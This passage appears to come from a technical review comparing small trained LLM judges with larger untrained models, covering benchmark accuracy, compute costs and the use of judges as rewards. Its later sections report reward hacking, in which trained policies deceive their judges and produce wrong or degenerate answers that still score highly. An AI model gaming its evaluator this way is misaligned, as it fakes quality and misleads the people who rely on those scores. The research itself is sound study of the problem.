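The reward still depends on gpt-oss-120B's judgment. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored the critiques for 200 prompts and chose the same best critique as gpt-oss-120B 89.5% of the time. Three students also compared final answers to 50 writing prompts, without knowing which model had written them. On 35 prompts, the majority preferred the writer trained with the 8B critic to the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's feedback, and on 7 they preferred the reverse. The students didn't judge the critiques, so their votes don't show how often the critic's claims were true.

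## Small trained judges compared with larger untrained ones

A developer who wants more accurate verdicts can train a small judge or prompt a larger model without training it. How much less accurate the small judge is depends on what the test requires and how old the two models are.

### J1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters

Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama models of both sizes in the same way and tested them on the same benchmarks before and after training. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, along with the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and no special training as a judge. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two untrained models the small one closed through training. On JudgeBench, for example, it closed (42.0 − 32.3) / (48.6 − 32.3) = 60%.

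| Benchmark | 8B, untrained | 8B, J1 | 70B, untrained | 70B, J1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 | 88.6 | 125% |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 102% |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 69.3 | 71.7 | 82% |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 60% |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 | 76.5 | 41% |
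| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 41% |

The trained 8B judge scored higher than the untrained 70B model on RM-Bench and matched it on RewardBench, which was also used to select J1. Many pairs in these two tests check for biases that training can correct, such as preferring the better-formatted answer. JudgeBench and PPE Correctness more often require the judge to know or work out the right answer.

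The results by subject within PPE Correctness fit this explanation. Training closed 70% of the gap on competition mathematics and 59% on MMLU-Pro's exam questions. It closed only 32% on programming, 18% on graduate-level science and 13% on following precise instructions.

The 8B model is Llama 3.1 and the 70B model is the newer Llama 3.3, so part of the gap between them comes from Meta's later training methods, not from size. Saha and colleagues' results for EvalPlanner include the untrained Llama-3.1-70B on four of these benchmarks. Against that model, the trained 8B judge closes 178% of the gap on RM-Bench, 127% on FollowBenchEval and 112% on RewardBench, but still only 54% on JudgeBench.

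Training improves the large model too, so it does not substitute for scale. The 70B judge gained 7.9 points on RewardBench and 11.4 on JudgeBench. On benchmarks where the judge has to find real errors, training widened the gap between the two sizes, with the 70B model's lead growing from 11.0 to 13.7 points on PPE Correctness and from 16.3 to 18.0 on JudgeBench.

Some of J1's improvement doesn't require training in judging. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Llama models of both sizes on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning to improve their general reasoning. The resulting 8B model, which wasn't trained as a judge, scored 58.4% on PPE Correctness, 3.7 points above the ordinary Llama model, compared with J1's gain of 4.5. It scored 69.3% on RM-Bench, a gain of 15.3 points compared with J1's 19.4. On RewardBench it gained only 4.2 points compared with J1's 16.2, and on JudgeBench it scored slightly below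 the ordinary Llama model. J1's training on both orders of each pair may explain part of its advantage on JudgeBench, which measures position-consistent accuracy.

### What the smaller judge saves

A common estimate is that a model performs two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. With a 1,000-token prompt and 500 tokens of reasoning, one judgement by an 8B model takes

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 1{,}500 = 2.4 \times 10^{13}$$

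operations. The same judgement takes a 70B model $2.1 \times 10^{14}$, nearly nine times as many.

A developer could spend the saving on a majority vote. If the 8B judge reads the prompt once and writes 32 judgements, it needs

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1{,}000 + 32 \times 500) = 2.7 \times 10^{14}$$

operations, which is more than a single judgement by the 70B model. (About 24 votes would cost the same.) With 32 votes, the trained 8B judge reaches 61.9% on PPE Correctness, and the untrained 70B model gets 65.7% with one judgement. On this test the larger model is therefore both cheaper and more accurate than the small judge with voting. Competition mathematics is the exception. There the vote brings the 8B judge to 76.6%, compared with 73.1% for the untrained 70B model.

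Counting operations leaves out memory size and read speed, which also matter in practice. At 16 bits per parameter, the 70B model needs 140 gigabytes, too much for one 80-gigabyte H100 chip, while the 8B model needs 16. Speed also often depends less on arithmetic than on how fast the chip can read the model's parameters from memory. Votes generated in parallel share each read of the parameters, so 32 votes may take less extra time than the estimate suggests.

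The estimate also leaves out training. J1 used about 22,000 training pairs, each in two orders with five judgements per order, which makes 220,000 judgements for one pass through the data. Writing a judgement takes $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations, and learning from it takes about three times that. The total is roughly $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which the 8B judge would save after replacing about 110,000 judgements by a 70B model. Training a policy can require that many judgements in a single run, but someone who only ranks a few finished models may never need so many. Including failed runs and the compute used to make the training pairs would raise the break-even number.

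A model's total size can also be a poor guide to how much computation it needs. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 37 billion of 671 billion. Each token therefore takes about half as many operations as in Llama-70B, although R1 tends to write much longer reasoning.

### A newer model without training

While researchers train a judge, developers release better general-purpose models. Whitehouse and colleagues later applied J1's method to Qwen3-32B, training it to judge both pairs of answers and single answers. In the table, PPE is the average of the benchmark's two parts.

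| Judge | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 65.8 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, J1 | 69.6 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 66.5 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, J1 | 71.8 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 80.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 72.1 | 86.4 | 86.1 | 75.7 | 66.8 | 77.4 |
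| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 78.4 |

The untrained Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters as the trained Llama judge but a higher average score. It leads by almost 11 points on JudgeBench.

The trained Qwen judge beats both R1 and o3 on three of the five benchmarks. This is one of the better-supported cases of a trained judge outperforming much larger or more expensive models. But the untrained Qwen model was already level with o3 on average and about a point behind R1. Judge training added 3.5 points, compared with 10.7 for Llama. On JudgeBench it added only 0.6 points, or about two pairs out of 350. It helped much more on PPE Correctness, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 76.8%.

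*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of open models chose a judge to compare answers during training. They had been using Qwen3-235B, which occupied four servers, and looked for a smaller model that would fit on one. None of the candidates had been specially trained as a judge.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, average of four subjects | 77.5 | 79.1 | 84.0 |
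| RewardBench 2 | 76.1 | 65.5 | 76.5 |
| RewardBench 2, Ties only | 76.0 | 44.0 | 87.1 |

The 27B model matched or beat Qwen3-235B, which is almost nine times its size. The smaller model saves more memory and server capacity than computation, because it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token while Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion. Newer models did not always judge well. Qwen3.5-35B, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, did well on JudgeBench but poorly on questions with several good answers.

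These results are harder for small trained judges to match than the untrained Llama models' scores, and some published judges score below even the Llama models. In *JudgePanel* (2026), the trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 3 to 7 points below the untrained Llama-3.3-70B on all four benchmarks. *JudgePanel* found that judge-trained models, including some with 70 billion parameters, don't consistently outperform general-purpose ones. It also reports that its own compact judge beat every model in the comparison.

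### Claims to beat a named larger model

Ankner and colleagues claimed an early win for a small judge, their 8B CLoud model, which outscored a 70B scalar reward model on RewardBench's chat and safety categories. Both models had trained on the same preference labels, so the comparison is between writing a critique and having more parameters. The claim covers only two of the four categories, and a judge can do well in both by recognising a strong model's style or a refusal. The result is little evidence of how the models compare on the other two, hard chat and reasoning.

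The boldest recent claim comes from Together AI, which sells fine-tuning. Its *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) reports that DPO raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on part of RewardBench 2 from 57.9% to 62.6%, while GPT-5.2 scored 61.6%. At the listed prices, a thousand judgements of the length assumed above would cost about $8.75 with GPT-5.2 and $0.45 with gpt-oss-120b.

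The difference in accuracy is much less convincing. The trained model got three more of the 297 test items right than GPT-5.2, and with a sample of that size each score is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Qwen3-235B scored 62.6% before the same training and 61.3% after it.

The scoring also disadvantages GPT-5.2 because ties earn no credit. Together AI showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed. GPT-5.2 tied on 71 items and chose the worse answer on 43, while the untrained Qwen3-235B tied on 48 and chose the worse answer on 63. If a tie counts as half right, which approximates accuracy in a single order, GPT-5.2 scores 73.6% and Qwen3-235B 70.7%.

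Something also seems to have gone wrong in the Focus category, which tests whether an answer stays on the subject. The four untrained judges averaged 10.1%, although guessing in both orders would give about 25%. Qwen3-235B scored 87.5% on Focus in the *Apertus 1.5* tests.

The DPO pairs in this experiment were the good and bad answers themselves, so the training taught gpt-oss-120b to write better answers, not to evaluate them. The result therefore isn't evidence about critiques. A 120B model also isn't small, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2. Overall, there is very little evidence for preferring trained judges to current frontier models.

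A small model's higher benchmark score may also not carry over to its intended use. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used the untrained Qwen3-235B to produce scores for preference data, even though an 8B scalar reward model did better on RewardBench 2, because models fine-tuned on the 8B model's scores became significantly worse in early experiments.

### Learning to judge or learning one labeller's preferences

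A trained judge can do well on a test because it has become better at evaluating answers, or because it has learned what the people or models who labelled its training data tend to prefer. Only better evaluation will help much with unfamiliar tasks.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each on the others' test sets and on tasks that none had been trained for. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of these judges and GPT-4. LLMBar contains pairs of answers, only one of which follows the instruction. In its four adversarial parts, the wrong answer looks better on the surface.

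| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Multi-turn conversations | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23–47 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 55.2 | 59.0 | 17–43 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 51.7 | 70.0 | 21–47 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.9 | 93.5 | 64–77 |

JudgeLM came close to GPT-4 on its own test, whose labels came from GPT-4, but fell 18 points behind it on multi-turn conversations. On the adversarial pairs, all the small judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have preferred the more polished wrong answers. The fourth judge, Prometheus, was trained to grade single answers. Its grades correlated at 0.86 with the labels on its own test, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4, but the pairwise judges reached only about 0.4 on that test.

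The judges had also largely stopped responding to instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J to assess only whether answers were factual, its accuracy on one set of questions was 58.3%, versus 59.6% with its usual general prompt. When they asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before giving a verdict, both kept to their original format and wrote no explanation first.

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning had turned these models into classifiers for a single task. To test this, they trained three new judges on JudgeLM's data: a 7B language model that generated its verdict as text, the same model with a classification layer, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about one-twentieth the size. They scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, respectively, and agreed with one another far more than with GPT-4. Because the small classifier nearly matched the language models, the test probably doesn't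 measure much reasoning.

These results are a reason for caution about judges trained on one format and one source of labels. They apply less directly to newer judges, which reason before giving a verdict and are trained with reinforcement learning. J1's training labels came from altered instructions and from mathematics problems with known answers, while those in its six tests came from voters, checkers and other sources. J1 still improved on every test at both sizes. The 70B version gained only 0.4 points in agreement with Chatbot Arena's voters but 7.2 on PPE Correctness, as one would expect if it had learned to find errors rather than a particular group's taste.

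Newer judges have also done better on the kind of pair that older ones judged poorly. RewardBench's hard chat category includes LLMBar's adversarial pairs, and the self-taught 70B judge improved greatly in that category, though it was trained on similar pairs.

A more controlled test separates what a judge learns about judging from what it learns about particular questions. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three judges on about 70,000 pairs of solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems, using example judgements written by GPT-4o. They tested the judges on new solutions to both training problems and unseen ones. The scores are position-consistent accuracy after training with DPO and a supervised term.

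| Judge | Familiar problems, untrained | Familiar problems, trained | New problems, untrained | New problems, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.7 | 67.3 | 29.1 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37.7 | 81.3 | 38.0 | 71.1 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the judges don't fully generalise to new problems. The untrained models did equally well on familiar and new problems, so the difference after training comes from the training, probably because the judges memorised some of the answers. Most of the improvement still carried over to new problems. Llama gained 36.7 points on familiar problems and 31.5 on new ones, so 86% of the gain didn't depend on having seen the problem. For the 24B judge, the figure was 76%.

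Both trained 8B judges also beat the untrained 24B model by more than 20 points on new problems. A small judge can outperform a larger one when its training data closely match the task. This test uses the same type of problem, sources of solutions and definition of "better" as the training set, so it cannot show whether the judges would do as well at judging other kinds of text, such as legal advice.

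The two kinds of judge can be combined. Huang and colleagues ran the small judge on every case, then sent GPT-4 the half with the lowest confidence. They measured confidence by how concentrated the judge's next-token probabilities were, compared with those of the model before fine-tuning. With JudgeLM as the small judge, average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9% at half the cost. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%, so selecting cases by confidence accounts for roughly 3 of the 8 points gained.

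### Judges weaker than the model they judge

To help people oversee stronger models, small judges have to evaluate answers to problems they might not be able to solve. Singh and colleagues tested a mild version of this. They divided the models that wrote the solutions into a weaker group, which solved 17–26% of the problems in one attempt, and a stronger group, which solved 42–50%. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B belong to the weaker group. The table shows how accurately each judge evaluated the stronger group's solutions to new problems.

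| Judge | Untrained | Trained on the weaker group's solutions | Trained on the stronger group's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.0 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

An 8B judge trained only on weaker models' solutions still learned most of what it needed to judge stronger models' solutions. Training on the stronger models' solutions added another 4 to 8 points, so retraining a judge is worthwhile when the models it evaluates improve.

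Judges were less accurate on the stronger group's solutions than on the weaker group's, whether or not they had been trained on the weaker group's. Singh and colleagues stress the drop in the trained judges and infer that such judges are not future-proof. But Llama's accuracy dropped by 3.0 points without training and 3.2 with it, and Ministral's by 4.7 without and 3.5 with, so for the 8B judges the drop probably means that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Only the 24B judge's accuracy dropped clearly more with training (6.2 points, against 2.7 without).

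The experiment also leaves out problems that only the stronger models can solve, because Singh and colleagues kept a problem only if models in both groups had solved it on some attempts and failed on others. The results therefore can't show how well a judge would do on those harder problems.

JudgeBench is a more demanding test for an 8B judge because the answers come from GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions, and found that judging an answer was not easier overall than producing one. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. The results varied by subject. GPT-4o judged mathematics better than it solved it (75.0% against 58.9%), but judged programs worse than it wrote them (59.5% against 73.8%). The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because guessing gets 25% of the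 pairs right and usually a much smaller share of the questions.

So a judge's ability to solve the problem seems to limit how well it can judge, but training can still help. Tan and colleagues tested judges that the company Skywork had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1.

| Subject | 8B, untrained | 8B, Skywork judge | 70B, untrained | 70B, Skywork judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 38.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 55.8 |
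| Reasoning | 45.9 | 54.1 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics | 44.6 | 73.2 | 60.7 | 73.2 |
| Coding | 33.3 | 33.3 | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Overall | 40.9 | 53.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 |

The trained 8B judge matched the untrained 70B model overall. Its score rose sharply in mathematics but did not improve in coding. The untrained 8B model scores higher here than the 32.3% that Whitehouse and colleagues report because the prompts differ, and because Tan and colleagues also gave credit when a judge was right with the responses in one order and declared a tie when they were swapped.

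Tan and colleagues also found that an 8B scalar reward model from Skywork scored 62.3%, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o, and they conclude that a specialised verifier built from a weak model can judge a stronger one. The comparison exaggerates the reward model's lead, because a scalar model would score 50% on this test by guessing, twice what a pairwise judge would. In coding, four of the five scalar models they tested scored exactly 50%. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because the pairs come from questions on which it had already made mistakes.

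J1's results look more modest when measured the same way. Its scores can be converted to single-order accuracy by giving half credit for pairs on which the verdict flips when the answers are swapped. By this measure, on answers from a model as strong as GPT-4o, the 8B Llama judge improves from 51.0%, about the level of guessing, to 55.9% after training. The trained 70B judge reaches 70.3%.

Qwen3.6-27B, a newer small model, reaches 84.0% on JudgeBench without any training as a judge, so for models like it, GPT-4o's answers are no longer the work of a stronger model. Using answers from a different model can make the test hard again. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o's fell from 56.6% to 53.9%, even though the new pairs no longer came from GPT-4o's own mistakes.

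## Trained judges as the reward for training other models

When a judge supplies the reward for training a policy, its scores influence which answers it has to score next, whereas the answers in a benchmark are fixed. After a few hundred training steps, the judge may be scoring text unlike anything in its own training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the judge must then extrapolate beyond familiar answers instead of interpolating between them.

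Training a policy against a judge also makes the answers that the judge overrates more common. Suppose a judge gives top marks to any answer with a certain fault, and one answer in 1,000 has it. This hardly affects the judge's accuracy on a test. But if each training step raises the odds of the fault by 5%, about 12% of the policy's answers have the fault after 100 steps and about 95% after 200.

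The result is reward hacking, in which a policy gets a higher score from its judge without a matching gain in quality. It is easiest to detect on problems with known answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve reasoning problems from an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

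The same failure can go unnoticed in essays and stories because they have no answer key. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated texts among those that a reward model scores highly but people rate poorly. It concludes that a reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs does not guarantee a good policy.

Two judges with the same accuracy can also train different policies, and Raychev and colleagues derive the reason for DPO. Let $\Delta$ measure how much more strongly the policy favours the better of two answers than its frozen starting copy does. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $-\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it labels the pair the wrong way round. The gradient of the loss sets the direction in which training moves the policy's parameters. A wrong label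 changes it by

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta \nabla \Delta,$$

which differs from pair to pair. If a judge's mistakes have nothing in common, their effects tend to cancel out. If the same number of mistakes all favour longer answers, the effects add up and the policy learns to write at length. Test accuracy counts the mistakes but doesn't show whether they point the same way.

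### Policies trained on a reference judge's labels

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested their Qwen3 judges as rewards for training other models. gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge that had labelled the Qwen3 judges' training data, also graded the resulting policies. The design comes from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton's 2022 study of scalar reward models.

The three policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each instruction, the policy wrote eight answers, the judge scored each from 0 to 9, and GRPO made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward was the judge's expected score. If the judge assigned a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward was 7.4, so two answers with the same most likely score could still receive different rewards. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours. A reasoning judge used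 32 A100 chips, as many as the policy being trained.

Every direct-verdict judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the peak was generally higher and the fall came later.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with the 14B judge, and neither prevented the hacking. The first was a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point, which they tested at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The second was to give the judge a rubric from the reference judge for each instruction.

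Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also reached nearly the maximum score from their own judges, but this time their scores from the reference judge kept rising too, provided their own judges had first trained on the reference judge's reasoning. The rise was slow until between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster. The table compares several judges by their agreement with the reference judge on the fixed test (alpha × 100) and by what happened to the policies trained with them.

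| Judge | Training | Agreement | Policies, as scored by the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict only | Scores | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, verdict only, with rubrics | Scores | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | GRPO alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | Reference judge's short reasoning | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | Reference judge's long reasoning, then GRPO | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |
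| 4B, reasoning | Reference judge's long reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |

Agreement on the fixed test does not predict these outcomes. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less often than the 14B judge with rubrics did, yet the policies trained with it ended with much higher scores. It also agreed no more often than the 8B judge trained with GRPO alone, whose policies hacked their reward.

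Medium-length reasoning produced better policies than short reasoning but, on average, worse ones than long reasoning. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge peaked higher and then declined less than those trained with a 1.7B judge that gave its verdict directly. An untrained Qwen3-4B that reasons before scoring improved the policies only slightly, although its own scores for them rose quickly.

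A smaller experiment with pairwise 8B judges showed the same pattern. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers that it beat. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and training took about six times as long as with pointwise scores.

When Liu and colleagues read the best-scoring policy's answers, they found that it had learned to deceive the judges, including GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. High scores from the reference judge are therefore not evidence that these policies answer well, and neither is the roughly 90% win rate that GPT-4.1 gave one of them in creative writing on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

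The results can be interpreted in two ways. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning, and that supervising the steps of an evaluation may matter more than supervising its result. But a judge that learns to reason like the reference judge probably also acquires its weaknesses, and a policy that exploits one of those weaknesses would then exploit both judges. Human ratings of the policies' answers would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues did not collect any. They suggest using several judges and continuing to train them against the policy's new answers.

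### Policies trained by story judges

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their 32B reference judge, trained on Reddit votes, gives a verdict without reasoning. They used its labels to train smaller judges with 0.6B to 14B parameters, using supervised fine-tuning for the direct-verdict judges and GRPO for the reasoning judges. On the fixed test, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

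The policies have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and are trained by online DPO, which uses new preference pairs throughout training. Each policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the program discards the pair. Otherwise, DPO makes the preferred story more likely.

Every 10 steps, Raychev and colleagues saved sample stories from the policy. The reference judge then compared stories from different policies and stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A policy that leads by $d$ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

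$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

The direct-verdict judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. A positive gap in the table means the direct-verdict judge did better. The last column converts the gap into the share of comparisons that the direct-verdict judge's policy should win.

| Policy | Judge | Gap in peak rating | 95% interval | Expected wins |
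|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The average gap is 126 points. Using each policy's five best snapshots instead of its single best gives the same seven wins and an average gap of 107.

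Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals only reflect uncertainty from the particular comparisons that the reference judge made. Each setting had one training run per kind of judge, and a second run might have given a different gap. If the two kinds of judge were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time.

The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains. On average they ended 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 points for policies trained with direct-verdict judges. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating based on the reference judge fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating based on its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971. A policy trained with the untrained version of that judge had a reference rating of 542 at step 460.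 Training the judge had raised the policy's peak by about 260 points, but by the end the policy was no longer reliably ahead of the one trained with the untrained judge.

With 4B reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smallest were near their best when training ended. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though they did not test this.

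### Choosing a checkpoint and a size

Raychev and colleagues trained policies with several versions of a 4B reasoning judge and found that the most accurate version was not the best reward. The version from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than the one from step 300, with 82.3%. The size of the difference is uncertain because they published fitted curves for this experiment, which also used 40,000 prompts instead of the main experiment's 90,000. Still, a developer who picks a checkpoint by test accuracy alone could pick the wrong one.

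Judge size mattered more consistently, at least for direct-verdict judges. For a 4B policy, the five best ratings averaged 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when the judge is already larger than the policy. Among the reasoning judges, the 8B did slightly better than the 14B (1,488 against 1,437).

Enlarging the policy can help too. With direct-verdict judges, an 8B policy with a 4B judge reached 1,645, compared with 1,513 for a 4B policy with an 8B judge. With reasoning judges, the pair with the larger judge did better, reaching 1,488 compared with 1,402. All these pairs have the same total number of parameters, but they don't use the same amount of computation, because a reasoning judge writes much more text.

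Keeping the policy close to its starting point did not help here either. Lowering DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, which lets the policy move further, raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122.

### Limits of the story result

The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also had different training objectives. The reference judge may favour the judges that did better. Like them, it is a direct-verdict Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so they may share some of its biases.

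A high rating from this reference judge is also weak evidence of good writing. The judge was trained on stories written by people, and nobody measured whether it agreed with readers about the policies' stories. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the direct-verdict judge began with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues checked two of the settings with another judge, Qwen3-235B, which compared 40 pairs of stories in each. The policy trained with the direct-verdict judge won 17 of 40 comparisons in the 4B-judge setting and 25 of 40 in the 14B-judge setting. Overall it won 42 of 80 (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%), so the check does not establish which kind of judge is better.

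This result casts doubt on the size of the advantage. The rating gaps in these two settings, 135 and 269 points, imply about 60 wins out of 80 if the judge shares the reference judge's preferences. Part of the shortfall may be because Qwen3-235B used different criteria and saw each pair in only one order.

### Reconciling the two experiments

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their opposite rankings.

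| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | General instructions | Short stories |
| Reference judge | Reasons before scoring | Gives only a verdict |
| Training of reasoning judges | Reference judge's reasoning, then GRPO; or GRPO alone | GRPO alone |
| Training of policies | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Policies the reference judge rated higher | Those of judges trained on its reasoning | Those of direct-verdict judges, in 7 of 8 settings |

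The most informative difference is in how each study trained its reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on verdicts alone, and their reference judge wrote no reasoning that a smaller judge could learn from. When Liu and colleagues trained judges on scores alone, those judges led to reward hacking, much as the direct-verdict judges did. The results are therefore compatible if reasoning learned from verdicts or scores alone gives no lasting advantage once the judge is used as a reward.

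The exception among the story judges is weak evidence against this interpretation. With a 0.6B policy, the reasoning judge led by 35 points, but the interval for that lead includes zero, and the policy was still near its peak when training stopped.

LatentRM is a more serious counterexample. It also learned to write evaluations without a teacher's reasoning, and a policy trained with it won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained with a scalar model. But LatentRM rewards an evaluation for helping a second model rank the answers, not for reaching the right verdict. Another language model judged the comparisons, and the result doesn't show whether the advantage would last through longer training.

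### Tests that a program can grade

In a third experiment, Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of their reasoning judges on prompts from Chatbot Arena, then tested each policy on eight benchmarks. Five have answers that a program can check without a judge: two mathematics contests and tests of graduate-level science, coding and following precise instructions. Language models grade the other three. The table gives the average scores for each group.

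| Judge used as the reward | Five program-checked tests | Three model-graded tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
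| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

Training the judges on verdicts alone lowered the policies' overall average by 0.5 points at 8B and raised it by 0.3 at 14B, compared with using the same judges untrained. Rewarding the judges' reasons as well raised the average by about 2 points over verdict-only training at both sizes. These results fit that reading, but every judge in the experiment reasons, so we can't tell whether a direct-verdict judge would have done better.

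None of the judges improved the policy's average on the program-checked tests, so all the overall gains came from tests graded by language models. Lai and colleagues interpret the losses on the program-checked tests as the usual side effect of training on general conversation, and the starting policy was already strong in mathematics and coding. The model-graded gains may be real improvements in conversation, but they could also partly reflect preferences that the judges and the grading models share.

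The same researchers found another case in which judges with similar test accuracy produced very different policies. RRM-32B, a specialised reasoning judge, and Qwen3-14B, which had not been trained as a judge, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three judge benchmarks. The policy's reward rose steadily in training with either judge, but its benchmark scores improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

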